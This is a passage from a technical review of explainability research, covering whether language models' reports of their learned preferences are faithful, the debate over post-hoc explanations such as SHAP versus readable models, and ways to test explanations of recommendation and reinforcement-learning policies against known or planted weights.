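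Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, are more sceptical. They set two conditions for introspection. The model's report must depend on internal states that no one could work out from the input alone, and the model must represent something about those states, not merely be influenced by them. They call the study by Plunkett and colleagues the most carefully controlled positive result in the field and say its random weights address the first condition well. It is unclear whether the study meets the second, since the model may be retrieving a stored fact such as "Macbeth likes high ceilings".

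Singh and colleagues' own experiments show why the first condition needs a control. In an earlier study by another group, language models had learned to predict labels that the researchers had computed from the models' internal states. Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers using only the representation of the input words before the model had processed them, and these classifiers predicted the labels at least as well as the language models. When the team broke the link between the labels and the meaning of the text, the language models' accuracy fell almost to that of always guessing the most common label.

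Singh and colleagues also point out that an outsider who can collect a model's choices can estimate its weights without asking it. Plunkett and colleagues obtained the learned weights this way. In this setting, a regression on 50 choices explains the model better than a self-report does. Self-reports would be most useful where choices are too rare or too complicated to analyse this way, but nobody can check the reports directly in those cases.

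### Newer models and a test of shared mechanisms

In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) repeated the choice training on open models, whose parameters anyone can inspect. They used five sizes of Qwen3, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and two sizes of the newer Gemma-4. They left each model's original parameters fixed and trained a small set of additional ones, called an adapter. None of the training examples contained a report.

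In a tuned version of the largest Qwen3 model, the same two correlations, between target and learned weights and between learned and reported weights, developed at very different times. From checkpoint 1,000 to checkpoint 3,000, the first rose from 0.82 to 0.92 and the second from 0.25 to 0.83. Someone who tested only the choices would have seen a modest improvement and missed that the reports went from nearly useless to fairly accurate.

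All the Qwen3 models eventually reached about 0.9 on the choices, but only the largest model in the size comparison began to report its new preferences. The models with 4 and 8 billion parameters ended with negative correlations, so their reports tended to contradict their choices. Atkinson and colleagues have no firm explanation for this. With Gemma-4, only some runs of the larger model combined good choices with accurate reports, and the reports either improved along with the choices or stayed poor. The delay in reporting may therefore be specific to Qwen3 or to how Atkinson and colleagues trained it.

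Where the learned preferences are stored in the network seems to affect how accurately the model reports them. A language model processes text in a sequence of layers, and the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 has 40. Atkinson and colleagues got inaccurate reports when they trained adapters on all 40 layers, and much more accurate ones when they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20. Training only later layers never produced the same accuracy. They suggest that the model can describe a preference only if it is stored early enough for the model's existing machinery for putting information into words to use it.

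This led to a test that doesn't require reading the reports. If a report comes from the decision process, the same parts of the adapter should contribute to both the report and the choice. Atkinson and colleagues trained 32 pairs of small adapters, each pair on one new character. In each pair, one adapter was built on checkpoint 1,000 and reported badly, and the other was built on checkpoint 3,000 and reported well. For each adapter, they estimated how much every part contributed to the choices and to the reports, then calculated the cosine between the two lists of estimates.

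The cosine averaged 0.34 for the accurate reporters and 0.08 for the inaccurate ones, with a 95% interval of 0.16 to 0.36 for the difference. As a further check, the adapter was tested on one task with only the parts that mattered most for the other task switched on. The accurate reporters needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts to recover the same share of the adapter's effect.

The two groups' cosines overlap, so the test can't establish whether a particular adapter reports accurately. Every accurate adapter was also built on the later checkpoint and every inaccurate one on the earlier, so some of the difference between the groups could come from other changes between the checkpoints. Atkinson and colleagues avoided this problem in a separate analysis of 100 characters within checkpoint 1,000, but the correlation between the cosine and the accuracy of the reports was only 0.20, with an interval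 that barely excludes zero.

A report can also be accurate despite a low cosine, and they suggest that such a report may come from a "correct confabulator", a model that gives the right weights by a route unrelated to its decisions. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) tries to prevent this by changing a model's internal signals directly while training it to report them, so that it can't succeed by guessing from the text. This made the reports more accurate, particularly on data unlike the training examples. The improvement carried over to other positions in the text, but not to neurons or layers that the training had left out. A researcher who has verified a model's reports about some of its internal signals therefore still has to test its reports about others.

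## What the tests show about post-hoc and intrinsic explanations

Yi and colleagues present their linear method as an alternative to post-hoc explanations, which they distrust for reasons that largely follow Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). Rudin argues that people should make high-stakes decisions with models they can read, instead of using opaque models and explaining them afterwards. Researchers can check parts of this argument when they know the feature weights, but Yi and colleagues' simulation tests less of it than they suggest.

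### The case for models that people can read

Rudin writes that explanations of opaque models "must be wrong". An explanation that reproduced everything the model computes would be equivalent to the model and could replace it. Any explanation simpler than the model therefore has to differ from it somewhere. If an explanation agrees with the model in 90% of cases, it is wrong in the other 10%, and a reader can't tell whether their case is one of those.

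An explanation can match all of a model's predictions and still use different features. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organization ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores, found that it depended on race, and accused COMPAS of the same. But age and criminal history correlate with race, and COMPAS seems to be nonlinear, so a linear imitation could put weight on race even if COMPAS never uses it. Rudin suggests calling such imitations "summaries of predictions", since they show trends in the output and not how it was calculated.

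People usually accept an opaque model because they expect it to be more accurate. Rudin calls it a myth that readable models are necessarily less accurate, and says the difference is often small when the data consist of meaningful features. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. Reading the models helped the team find mistakes in the data, and correcting them improved the predictions significantly. She also describes a model with three if-then rules, based on age, sex and earlier offences, that is about as accurate as COMPAS, which has 130 or more inputs.

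She explains such results with the Rashomon set, the set of all models that predict a given dataset about equally well. This set is often large when data are limited, and a large set probably contains at least one model that people can understand.

### A readable model can be wrong about the world

The Rashomon argument implies that the true weights may be hard to find. If many models fit equally well, they may have different weights, and the data can't be used to tell whether the readable model has the true ones. Rudin considers this flexibility useful because experts can pick the model that makes most sense to them. That is reasonable if they need a decision rule they can check, but it doesn't help a platform learn why viewers finish clips.

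Generalized additive models add up one curve per feature, so people can read them as a set of graphs. In *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, Chang, Tan and colleagues (2020) trained three such models on the COMPAS data and found that they disagreed about the effects of features despite having similar accuracy. Race had no effect in one model and a strong effect in another. The defendant's length of stay had no effect in one and sharply raised the risk in another.

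Part of the reason is that some training algorithms tend to use few features, so an effect of race can appear in the curves of features correlated with race. The model that used few features had a prediction loss only 0.5% higher overall than a version that spread weight more widely, but 6.5% higher for Asian defendants. The second figure is uncertain because there were only 31 Asian defendants. *Challenges in interpretability of additive models* (2025) describes several ways in which data can fail to determine the curves of such models, and urges caution in calling them interpretable.

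Yi and colleagues criticize post-hoc explanations for describing only the model and not the real-world process behind the data. A regression coefficient has the same limitation, as Breiman pointed out in *Statistical Modeling* (2001). One of his examples is a study that used linear regression to relate university salaries to gender and 25 measures of academic performance. The coefficient for gender was statistically significant, and people accepted it as strong evidence of discrimination without asking whether a linear model suited the data.

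Checking the fit might not have helped. Breiman simulated a regression problem with seven features and a controlled amount of nonlinearity, and standard tests of fit didn't reject the linear model until the nonlinearity was extreme. Even when a model fits, a large coefficient may belong to a suppressor variable, which has no association with the outcome by itself. A readable model lets people see what it computes, but they still need other evidence that its weights are correct.

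### An explanation can be incomplete without being wrong

Rudin's claim that explanations must be wrong applies best to explanations meant to replace the model. A SHAP value measures only one feature's contribution to a single prediction, and it can be correct even though it leaves out most of the model.

Rudin also notes that, as an exception, an explanation can be completely faithful if the original model was simple enough to read. This exception covers some neural networks. If a network has learned a linear function, its SHAP slopes and a constant reproduce its output for every case, although nobody could have read those slopes from the network's thousands of parameters.

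For more complicated models, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) address part of the dispute mathematically in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*. They start with all the functions the model might be and keep those that match its prediction for one input. Then they keep only the functions that would also receive the same explanation. The explanation is informative if this last step makes the set less complex, measured by how well its functions can fit random noise.

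By this definition, SHAP is uninformative if the model could be any decision tree, but informative if the tree is known to be shallow. The slope at one input is uninformative if the model could be any smooth function, because the function could bend sharply right next to that input. It becomes informative if the function's steepness and curvature are limited. These results support Rudin's view of complex models, but they concern a single explanation of a single input. A researcher who collects explanations for thousands of viewers has much more information.

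Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, defend post-hoc explanations on practical grounds. They point out that human experts' explanations often don't match how those experts reached their judgments, and that scientists learn from idealized models that are strictly false. They also cite an experiment in which radiologists' accuracy in identifying lung lesions was 4.7 percentage points higher when the AI system highlighted the relevant parts of the X-ray. With the highlighting, the radiologists were more likely to follow the system's correct predictions and overrule its wrong ones.

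Hatherley and colleagues acknowledge that in other studies, explanations made people trust the system too readily or made the team less accurate. The benefit seems to depend on the setting. These experiments measure whether an explanation helps people, which it can do even if its weights are wrong.

*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) argues that researchers should refine post-hoc methods and validate them empirically instead of abandoning them. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (2024), however, finds few cases in which post-hoc importance scores were consistently faithful, and cites evidence that their faithfulness depends on both the task and the model. If that is right, researchers have to repeat the validation for each new kind of model and task.

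### What the video simulation adds

In Yi and colleagues' interpretability test, the coefficients from their method stayed closer to the true weights than the SHAP explanations of the kernel method and the neural network did, and produced fewer clipped weights. The test's design makes this apparent support for Rudin hard to interpret.

The simulated outcomes are linear in the features, apart from noise, so a linear model has the right form from the start, while a network has to learn it from noisy logged data. Yi and colleagues attribute the kernel method's modest predictive performance to the linear data, but they don't consider that this linearity could also explain the errors in the method's weights.

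A linear rule is an exceptional case because a post-hoc explanation of it can be complete. If the network had learned the rule, SHAP could have recovered the exact weights, so Rudin's argument about simplified explanations can't account for the distortion. The network may not have learned the rule, or there may have been an error in calculating or converting the SHAP values.

The test can't distinguish these possibilities, because Yi and colleagues applied SHAP only to the two opaque models and didn't use the crossed design from the previous section. The lasso is another reason for caution, because it is as transparent as the other linear models yet had almost as many clipped weights as the network.

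The network also had the smallest policy gap in the performance test, even though the data were linear. The simulation was so noisy that this is weak evidence that the network was better, but it doesn't show that a readable model can be used without losing performance.

On the two real datasets, from Kuaishou and the shopping platform Taobao, the opaque models earned higher rewards than the linear ones. On Taobao, the gradient descent version of the linear model came close, and the network took about 100 times as long to train as spectral cut-off. A company might well accept slightly lower rewards for faster training and a model its staff can understand.

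The simulation does support a narrower conclusion. If an analyst knows that the true rule is linear, which few platforms know about their viewers, fitting a suitably regularized linear model is a better way to find the weights than training one of these opaque models and applying SHAP, as Yi and colleagues did.

### A reward that depends on a combination of features

The product example from earlier is the opposite case. Newness (x₁) and viewer activity (x₂) are each −1 or 1 with equal probability, independently of each other, and the reward is x₁x₂.

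With these features, the least-squares weight on newness is the average of x₁ times the reward:

average of x₁ × x₁x₂ = average of x₂ = 0

The weight on activity is zero for the same reason. The fitted model gives every clip a score of zero, so its policy has to choose arbitrarily and earns 0 on average, while the best policy earns 1 every time. The two zero weights are easy to read and describe the model perfectly, but a reader could conclude from them that neither feature matters to viewers.

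A neural network can represent the reward exactly with two ReLU units:

ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(−x₁ − x₂) − 1

If both features are 1, this is 2 + 0 − 1 = 1. If they differ, it is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1.

SHAP then starts from the average prediction, which is 0. If it reveals newness first, the expected prediction stays at 0, because activity is still equally likely to be −1 or 1. If it reveals newness second, the expected prediction moves from 0 to x₁x₂. Averaging over the two orders gives newness and activity each a SHAP value of ½x₁x₂.

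| Newness | Activity | Prediction | SHAP value of newness | SHAP value of activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | −1 | −1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| −1 | 1 | −1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| −1 | −1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

These SHAP values are correct, and they show that both features matter. But the SHAP value of newness averages 0 for new clips and 0 for old ones, so its slope on newness is zero. Converting the SHAP values into one weight per feature gives the same two zeros as the linear model, because the SHAP slope equals the regression coefficient when features are independent.

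Averaging the absolute SHAP values avoids the zeros and gives 0.5 for each feature. But these averages would be the same if the reward were −x₁x₂, which requires the opposite policy, or 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂, which has no interaction. Even the full explanation of a single case can be ambiguous. When both features are 1, the product and the sum both predict 1 and give each feature a SHAP value of 0.5. If the platform then switches to an old clip, the sum falls to 0 and the product to −1. This is a small example of the problem Günther and colleagues describe.

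If the features aren't evenly balanced, the weight is no longer zero, but it depends on the audience. If 80% of viewers are active, activity averages 0.6, and the linear weight and the SHAP slope for newness are both 0.6. If only 20% are active, both are −0.6, although the reward rule is the same.

A partial interaction can also reduce the reward a linear policy earns. If the reward is 0.3x₁ + 0.5x₁x₂ and half the viewers are active, the linear weight on newness is 0.3. This is correct as an average, but the effect is 0.8 for active viewers and −0.2 for inactive ones. A linear policy always shows new clips and earns an average of 0.3 per clip, while the best policy earns 0.5.

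The researcher can find the interaction by calculating slopes separately for active and inactive viewers. In the pure product example, the SHAP slope for newness is 0.5 among active viewers and −0.5 among inactive ones. These slopes are half the actual effects of 1 and −1 because SHAP attributes the other half to activity.

A linear model can also recover the rule if the researcher adds the product as a third feature. The product then gets a weight of 1, and the model is still easy to read. But it is hard to know which products to add, since 15 features form 105 pairs and 72 features form 2,556.

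A small decision tree could also represent the rule. Common tree-building algorithms might miss it, because they choose one question at a time and neither feature on its own improves the predictions. Rudin criticizes these step-by-step methods and prefers algorithms that search for the best small model as a whole. The example is therefore evidence against giving each feature a single weight, not against readable models in general.

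### Whether readable policies earn less

*Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025) measured how much less reward simpler policies earn than the neural networks they were trained to imitate. Other researchers had already trained the networks. The main imitation method, DAgger, runs the simpler policy, records what the network would have done in each state the policy reaches, and retrains the policy on all the records so far. This worked better than training only on the network's own runs, probably because the policy also learned what to do after its own mistakes.

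The simpler policies came in 15 types and sizes: one linear, ten decision trees and four small neural networks. Half of the trees could combine several features in one split. The 16 environments were eight classic control problems, four simulated robots and four Atari games. In the Atari games, the policies received information about the objects on screen instead of raw pixels. The researchers trained about 40,000 policies in total.

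To compare such different policies without asking people to read them, Kohler and colleagues rewrote each one as a plain Python program that carries out its calculations one at a time. They used the time the program takes to choose an action as a proxy for the effort of working through one decision by hand, and the program's size as a proxy for the effort of reading the whole policy.

One of these programs is a linear policy for MountainCar, in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. The policy scores each of three actions from the car's position and velocity. Velocity has a weight of −30.8 in the score for pushing left and 8.2 in the score for pushing right, so the car tends to push in the direction it is already moving. These weights come from imitating choices, so they aren't directly comparable with Q weights.

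The researchers kept the best policy of each type and ran it for another 100 episodes. The table shows results from four environments.

| Environment | Numbers describing the state | Reward that counts as solving it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander | 8 | 200 | Simplifying the policy up to a point cost no reward, and a small network had the best balance |
| HalfCheetah | 17 | 3,000 | Some relatively simple policies solved it |
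| Pong | 20 | 14 | Only relatively simple policies solved it, and a tree had the best balance |
| Seaquest | 180 | 2,000 | No simplified policy solved it |

On the classic control problems, the simplified policies almost always matched the experts, but on the robots and Atari games they did worse on average. Making a policy readable therefore sometimes lowered reward, but not always. No type of policy had the best balance of readability and reward in every environment.

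The measures are limited because a program can be short and fast without having readable feature weights. The small network that did best on LunarLander is one such program, so its result doesn't show that a linear policy or a tree would do equally well. The failure on Seaquest is also hard to generalize from, because only about 400 of the 40,000 policies were for Atari games, and a simple policy that learned directly from rewards might do better than one that imitates a network.

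Kohler and colleagues had no true feature weights to compare against, so their results cover only reward. A policy can earn a high reward in these environments while relying on the wrong features.

### When each kind of explanation recovers the truth

A linear model's coefficients always describe that model correctly. They also match the true weights if the true Q-function is linear in the recorded features, the log is large and varied enough, and the training method doesn't shrink the weights much. Slopes from interventional SHAP match the true weights if the rule is linear, the network has learned it even for the altered inputs that SHAP creates, and the researcher converts the values to slopes correctly. LIME without bins can recover linear weights under similar conditions.

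The next table compares the two approaches for different rules, assuming plenty of data and a network that has learned the rule. The features are independent in the first three rows.

| True rule | Coefficients of a linear model | SHAP values of the network |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | Recover the weights | Their slopes recover the weights |
| Sum of one curve per feature | Give only an overall slope for each feature, which can be zero | Recover each curve when plotted against the feature |
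| Product of two features | Miss the interaction unless the product is a feature | Show that both features matter, but need separate slopes to show how they combine |
| Weighted sum in which two features are identical in the log | Can't show how to divide the weight between them | Can't show it either |

The second row would apply if viewers preferred clips of medium length. A linear weight on length could then be zero, while a plot of SHAP values against length would show the peak. Günther and colleagues note that SHAP is guaranteed to recover such curves when the model is a sum of them. A generalized additive model could also recover the curves, and people could read them directly from the model.

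A fair comparison of post-hoc and intrinsic explanations would therefore include environments from several rows. It would also include both linear readable models and ones with curves or interactions. The simulation by Yi and colleagues covers only the first row, where one weight per feature is enough.

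## Checking explanations of real policies whose true weights are unknown

The true weights of a real platform's policy are unknown, but researchers can still experiment on the policy. They can remove features, alter its inputs, or test whether an explanation predicts what it will do next. They can also build a simulator that resembles the platform and set the weights themselves.

### Leaving features out

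Yi and colleagues removed features from policies trained on logs from Kuaishou and Taobao. For Kuaishou, they split each user's daily viewing into sessions of six videos and kept 619 training sessions in which every video was among the 200 most popular. A video earned one point for each positive reaction, such as a click, a like or a comment, and lost one for a negative reaction. They trained their linear model with spectral cut-off, ranked the features by the size of their coefficients over the whole session, and measured the reward when the policy used only the top-ranked ones. For Taobao, they did the same with sessions of ten advertisements and a reward for clicks.

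| Dataset | Features used | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Kuaishou | All 34 | 0.599 |
| Kuaishou | Top 5 | 0.649 |
| Kuaishou | Top 4 | 0.599 or 0.649 |
| Taobao | All 14 | 0.02 |
| Taobao | Top 3 | 0.045 |
| Taobao | Top 2 | 0.025 |

The paper is inconsistent about the top four Kuaishou features, giving their reward as 0.599 in one sentence and 0.649 in the next.

Yi and colleagues conclude that a few features contain most of the information the policy needs. That may be true, and a smaller model needs less computation. But the increase in expected reward after dropping features is also evidence against the full model's weights. If the true Q-function were linear in the 34 features and the model had the right weights, its policy would already be the best available, and dropping features couldn't raise the expected reward. A real gain therefore means that some of the 34 weights were harmful or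 that a linear model was wrong for these viewers.

A wrong explanation can also score well on the test. Suppose again that new clips are always the popular ones and viewers care only about popularity. A model with all its weight on newness keeps its full reward when popularity is removed, although newness has a true weight of zero.

A comparison with random subsets would show whether the ranking itself helped. A researcher could try a hundred of the 46,376 possible sets of four features from the 34. If many also beat the full set, the gain comes from having fewer weights to estimate. The researcher should also choose the number of features using one part of the log and measure the reward on another, because the best of 34 subset sizes will look good partly by luck.

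Yi and colleagues rank the viewer's activity level first on Kuaishou, with 11.42% of the total, and say that it helps personalize recommendations. But the Q-function is linear, so a viewer's features add the same amount to the score of every candidate video, as viewer activity did for clips A and B. None of the listed features combines a viewer with a video. If every viewer has the same 200 candidates, the policy recommends the same video to all of them at a given step, unless the features of each case are rescaled together as in the simulation.

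On Taobao, the most influential features include the user's city tier, age group and gender. If these are the top three, the reduced model gives every advertisement the same score for a given user, so the rise from 0.02 to 0.045 can't come from choosing better advertisements.

The result could come from how the reward was estimated. The log contains viewers' reactions only to the videos the platform showed, and a new policy would often show others. If the platform had shown all 200 videos equally often, only about three of the 619 sessions would contain the new policy's choice at any one step. Analysts can reweight the matching sessions, but the estimates are very noisy with so few. They can also predict the missing reactions with a model, but it may share the policy's errors. In their account of the two case studies, Yi and colleagues don't explain which approach they used or whether they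 retrained the model for each subset.

### Masking and nudging the inputs

Instead of retraining a policy without some features, researchers can leave it as it is and change the feature values it receives. Xiong and colleagues built XRL-Bench around this idea in 2024. They trained policies for six games, four of which describe the state as a list of numbers, and scored seven explanation methods on those four. The benchmark has five measures:

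- AIM replaces the features that an explanation ranks highest with zeros and records how often the policy still chooses the same action. Lower is better.
- AUM does the same to the lowest-ranked features. Higher is better.
- PGI adds a little random noise to the highest-ranked features and records the average change in the model's output. Higher is better.
- PGU adds the noise to the lowest-ranked features. Lower is better.
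- RIS compares the relative change in an explanation with the relative change in the input, and takes the worst case among nearby inputs. Lower is better.

For the first four, the researchers vary the number of changed features and combine the results into one score.

TabularSHAP, the paper's own method, had the best result in seven of the eight comparisons that used zeros (two measures in each of four games). In the eight that used noise, it came first in only one, while LIME came first in four. The difference is largest in Cart Pole, a game with four state features in which the policy balances a pole on a moving cart.

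| Method | AIM (lower is better) | AUM (higher is better) | PGI (higher is better) | PGU (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabularSHAP | 0.134 | 0.960 | 0.452 | 0.522 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.260 | 0.837 | 0.654 | 0.311 |
| LIME | 0.613 | 0.564 | 0.646 | 0.329 |

The first two columns indicate that TabularSHAP found the important features and LIME ranked the features in roughly reverse order. But the last two indicate that LIME was right, and that the features TabularSHAP rated unimportant affected the output more than those it rated important.

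Xiong and colleagues blame the noise tests, which they say lack a solid theoretical basis. The two kinds of test also measure different things. Setting a feature to zero can change it a lot, while the noise changes it only slightly, so the tests can disagree for the same reason that contribution and sensitivity did in the example with three sine terms. The tests with zeros also score the chosen action, which TabularSHAP's decision trees learn to predict, and this may favour TabularSHAP. The researchers ranked features by both signed and absolute importance and kept the better score. Methods that produce only positive values get the same ranking both ways, so they do not benefit from this choice.

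RIS can't settle the matter, because an explanation that gives every feature the same weight in every case is perfectly stable.

Masking with zeros can also create unrealistic inputs when features are correlated. In the three-step environment with ρ = 0.9, a viewer with an engagement of 2 usually has a screen brightness between about 0.9 and 2.7. Setting brightness to zero puts it more than four standard deviations from what the network would normally see at that engagement. If the network's output changes, the cause may be the unusual input rather than reliance on brightness. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines a faithful explanation as one that predicts the effects of a set of changes to the input, and requires that the model's training covered inputs changed in that way.

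One remedy is to fill in plausible values given the other features, which requires a good model of how the features vary together. Another is to remove the features from the training data and retrain the network, known as remove-and-retrain. Liu and colleagues point out that retraining takes more computation and can mislead when features are highly correlated. For example, if the original network relies on newness, a network retrained without it can use popularity instead and perform just as well, making newness look unimportant.

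Since such measures disagree, it helps to test them. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, Selbæk and Hammer (2026) damaged explanations by known amounts and checked which of six measures detected the damage. Two established measures failed the test. Infidelity, which checks whether the reported weights predict the effect of noise on the output, could not reliably detect when an explanation's values had been shuffled, and a measure that rewards short, concentrated explanations gave the damaged version a better score than the intact one. Anyone scoring explanations of a real policy can run the same check by swapping some weights at random. If the score doesn't get worse, it isn't measuring what the researcher wants.

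### Predicting what the policy will do

An accurate explanation should let someone predict a model's output without running the model. To test this, Selbæk and Hammer turn an explanation into one curve per feature, add the curves together, and measure how much of the variation in the model's output the sum reproduces on new data. They fit only a constant to the output, so a second learning algorithm can't improve the explanation's score.

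For a linear Q-function, each curve is a straight line whose slope is the estimated weight. The test then detects weights that are far too small, which a test based only on choices can miss. It is weaker at separating the weights of correlated features. Suppose a model has a weight of 1 on newness and 0 on popularity. If both features have a standard deviation of 1 and their correlation is 0.9, an explanation with weights of 0.5 on each still reproduces 95% of the variation, although both weights are wrong by 0.5.

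In *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026) apply a similar principle to explanations written in ordinary language. Their CRAFTER-XAI-Bench uses Crafter, a survival game in which a player gathers materials, makes tools and meets monsters. They trained three policies, each with a different term added to the reward. Diamond Seeker earned extra points for achievements related to diamonds, Item Hoarder earned extra points for a larger inventory, and Pacifist lost points for attacking monsters. The policies can choose the same action in the same situation for different reasons, so general knowledge of the game isn't enough to explain them.

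The benchmark has 41 scenarios, each with a policy, a game state and a question, such as why the policy is making a pickaxe instead of a sword. Scoring an explanation takes three steps:

1. A language model reads the explanation and writes five predictions. Each names a change to the state and the action the policy should then take.
2. A program makes each change and runs the policy on the new state.
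3. The score is the share of predictions that match the policy's actual action.

The language model writes the tests, but whether they pass depends on the policy's behaviour. Kim and colleagues compared several ways of producing explanations and had a language model rate how fluent the explanations were.

| How the explanation was produced | Correct predictions | Fluency |
|---|---|---|
| Raw output of several explanation tools | 0.20 | 0.26 |
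| Language model without tools | 0.14 | 0.99 |
| Language model with tools and a planned workflow | 0.17 | 0.99 |
| The same, plus a general review of its draft | 0.18 | 0.96 |
| The same, plus tests of individual claims | 0.46 | 0.97 |

The last row is the researchers' own method, FAX. It splits a draft into claims, changes the game state to test the doubtful ones, and removes those that the policy's behaviour contradicts. When the researchers started from identical drafts, testing claims beat the general review by 0.22 (95% interval 0.16 to 0.28). Readers couldn't have identified the better explanations by their style, because a model that had never queried the policy wrote explanations that were almost perfectly fluent.

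FAX has an advantage in this test because it can try out changes to the state before the benchmark scores it on other changes. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't give any competing method the same number of extra queries. They also note that an explanation making a few simple claims may face easier tests than one describing a broad strategy, and suggest also testing every explanation on the same fixed set of states. The study had no human participants, so it is unknown whether the better explanations would help a person predict the policy.

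The same paper shows why such a test needs a baseline without access to the model being explained. On three familiar datasets about diabetes, reoffending and credit, the language model without tools scored 0.74, higher than FAX at 0.70. Common knowledge, such as the link between high glucose and diabetes, was often enough to predict how a classifier would behave. Kim and colleagues then retrained each classifier without its most important feature. The language model's score without tools fell to 0.60 according to their tables, or 0.68 according to their text, while FAX scored 0.71.

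For a policy that scores clips, a researcher can turn estimated weights into equally concrete predictions. In the first section's example, clip A leads clip B by 0.05 and topic match has a weight of 1.5. Raising clip B's topic match from 0.40 to 0.42 should leave the choice unchanged, and raising it to 0.45 should make the policy switch to clip B. If the switch happens between those values, the explanation has passed a demanding test of the weight on topic match relative to the gap between the clips. The test can't show whether every weight should be doubled or whether the weight on viewer activity is right, because neither change would affect the prediction.

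All of these tests compare an explanation with the policy, not with what viewers care about.

### Planting weights in a simulator fitted to real data

Checking the whole pipeline against known weights requires a simulator, and its results are more relevant if it is fitted to the real log. Liu and colleagues fitted one to data on wine quality. They measured how the 11 features vary together, generated artificial wines from a normal distribution with the same covariances, and labelled each one using the most similar real wines. On a scale from 0 (identical) to 1, the real and artificial distributions of single features differed by 0.20 on average. Explanations of models trained on the two datasets were also similar when tested on real wines.

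This copy has no planted weights, since the labels come from neighbouring wines. Matching covariances can also lose important structure. If one feature is the square of another, their covariance can be zero, and the normal distribution would make them independent. The normal distribution would also turn a yes-or-no feature, such as whether a Kuaishou user streams live, into values like 0.37.

A safer method keeps the real features and replaces only the outcomes. *Can Tabular Foundation Models Amortize Statistical Inference?* (2026) replaces the recorded labels in 13 public datasets with values computed from a designed function plus noise. *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness* (2025) instead fits models to real data and then replaces each label with a model's prediction. This labeling rule is known exactly and probably resembles the real one more than an invented formula would.

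A policy also needs states that respond to actions. The procedure could go as follows:

1. Draw viewers, clips and starting states from the real log.
2. Fit a model that predicts the next state from the current state and action.
3. Fit a reward rule to the log, and use its coefficients as the planted reward weights. Make further versions with some weights set to zero or reversed.
4. Add as much noise as the fitted rule leaves unexplained in the real rewards.
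5. Choose the logged actions with the probabilities the platform used, or an estimate of them.
6. Calculate the Q weights backwards from the last step, or measure local weights with paired sessions if no exact list exists.
7. Generate many logs of the same size as the real one, and run exactly the same training and explanation code on each.

The result applies to the real policy only if the simulator matches the platform in the respects that affect the estimates.

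| What must match | How to check it | What happens otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| How the features vary together | Compare their joint values, not only their averages | Methods that fail on correlated features look reliable |
| Which actions the log contains | Compare the clips shown in similar states | The simulated log is more informative than the real one |
| Noise and log size | Compare prediction errors on new sessions | The estimates look too precise |
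| The shape of the reward rule | Compare how much a flexible model improves on a linear one | The planted rule decides which method wins |
| The effect of actions on later states | Compare predicted and logged next states | The Q weights for early steps are wrong |

*FADO* (2026) shows that how well a method recovers effects can depend on the shape of the rule. The study planted effects in real features and measured how well several methods recovered them. On the same two sets of features, linear regression did best when the planted outcome was linear but did very poorly when it was a mixture of nonlinear functions.

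Another check is to compare explanations of models trained on the real data with explanations of models trained on the artificial data. *Improving the Generation and Evaluation of Synthetic Data* (2025) calculates feature importances for both and takes the cosine between the two lists. A low value suggests that the simulator differs from the platform, but a high value is weaker evidence that they are alike, because the explanation method may make the same mistake on both.

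A well-matched simulator can help an analyst interpret an estimate from the real log. Suppose the planted weight on newness is 0.30, and the explanation method's estimates over 100 simulated logs average 0.21, with a standard deviation of 0.03. If the same code gives 0.21 on the real log, the analyst has reason to suspect that the true weight is larger. Repeating the simulation with other planted weights shows which ones typically produce an estimate of 0.21.

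This reasoning fails if something outside the log affects viewers. For example, the platform might show more new clips at weekends, when people watch longer anyway, and the log doesn't record the day. The researcher can find out how much such an omission could distort the results by including a recorded feature in the planted rule and hiding it from the learning algorithm.

### Whether rankings from simulations hold on real data

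Researchers often use simulations to choose an explanation method, on the assumption that the best method there will also be best on real data. *AGOP-IxG* (Katakam, 2026) tested five methods in both settings. The new method, also called AGOP-IxG, adjusts a network's sensitivities to emphasize the directions in which its output changes most across the training data. On three synthetic tasks with known answers, its scores had the highest rank correlation with the correct importances. Katakam then applied remove-and-retrain to real data about incomes (Adult) and credit card defaults (Credit).

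| Method | Rank on the linear synthetic task | Rank on Adult | Rank on Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGOP-IxG | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| LIME | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| SHAP | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Integrated gradients | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Input × gradient | 5 | 2 | 5 |

The rank correlation between the methods' synthetic and real orders is −0.8 for Adult and 0.7 for Credit. With only five methods, either figure could easily be due to chance. On each real dataset, the best and worst methods also scored less than 0.01 apart. Katakam points out that the synthetic tasks score explanations of individual cases, while remove-and-retrain scores one overall ranking of features. The reversal on Adult may therefore come from the change of test rather than the change of data.

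Selbæk and Hammer avoid that problem by using their prediction-rebuilding test on all 13 real datasets and 9 synthetic designs. They compared SHAP with partial dependence plots, which set one feature to the same value in every case and average the model's predictions. SHAP did slightly worse when the features were independent, as their theory predicts, but better on real data with dependent features. An analyst who chose between the methods using a simulator with independent features would therefore have picked the wrong one for those datasets.

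Results from a neighbouring field are more encouraging. *SurvHTE-Bench* (2026) compares methods that estimate how much a treatment changes patients' survival. On ten datasets with real patient features and simulated outcomes, the results broadly agreed with those from fully synthetic data. Because the outcomes were still simulated, this shows only that the methods' rankings stayed broadly the same when the features were realistic.

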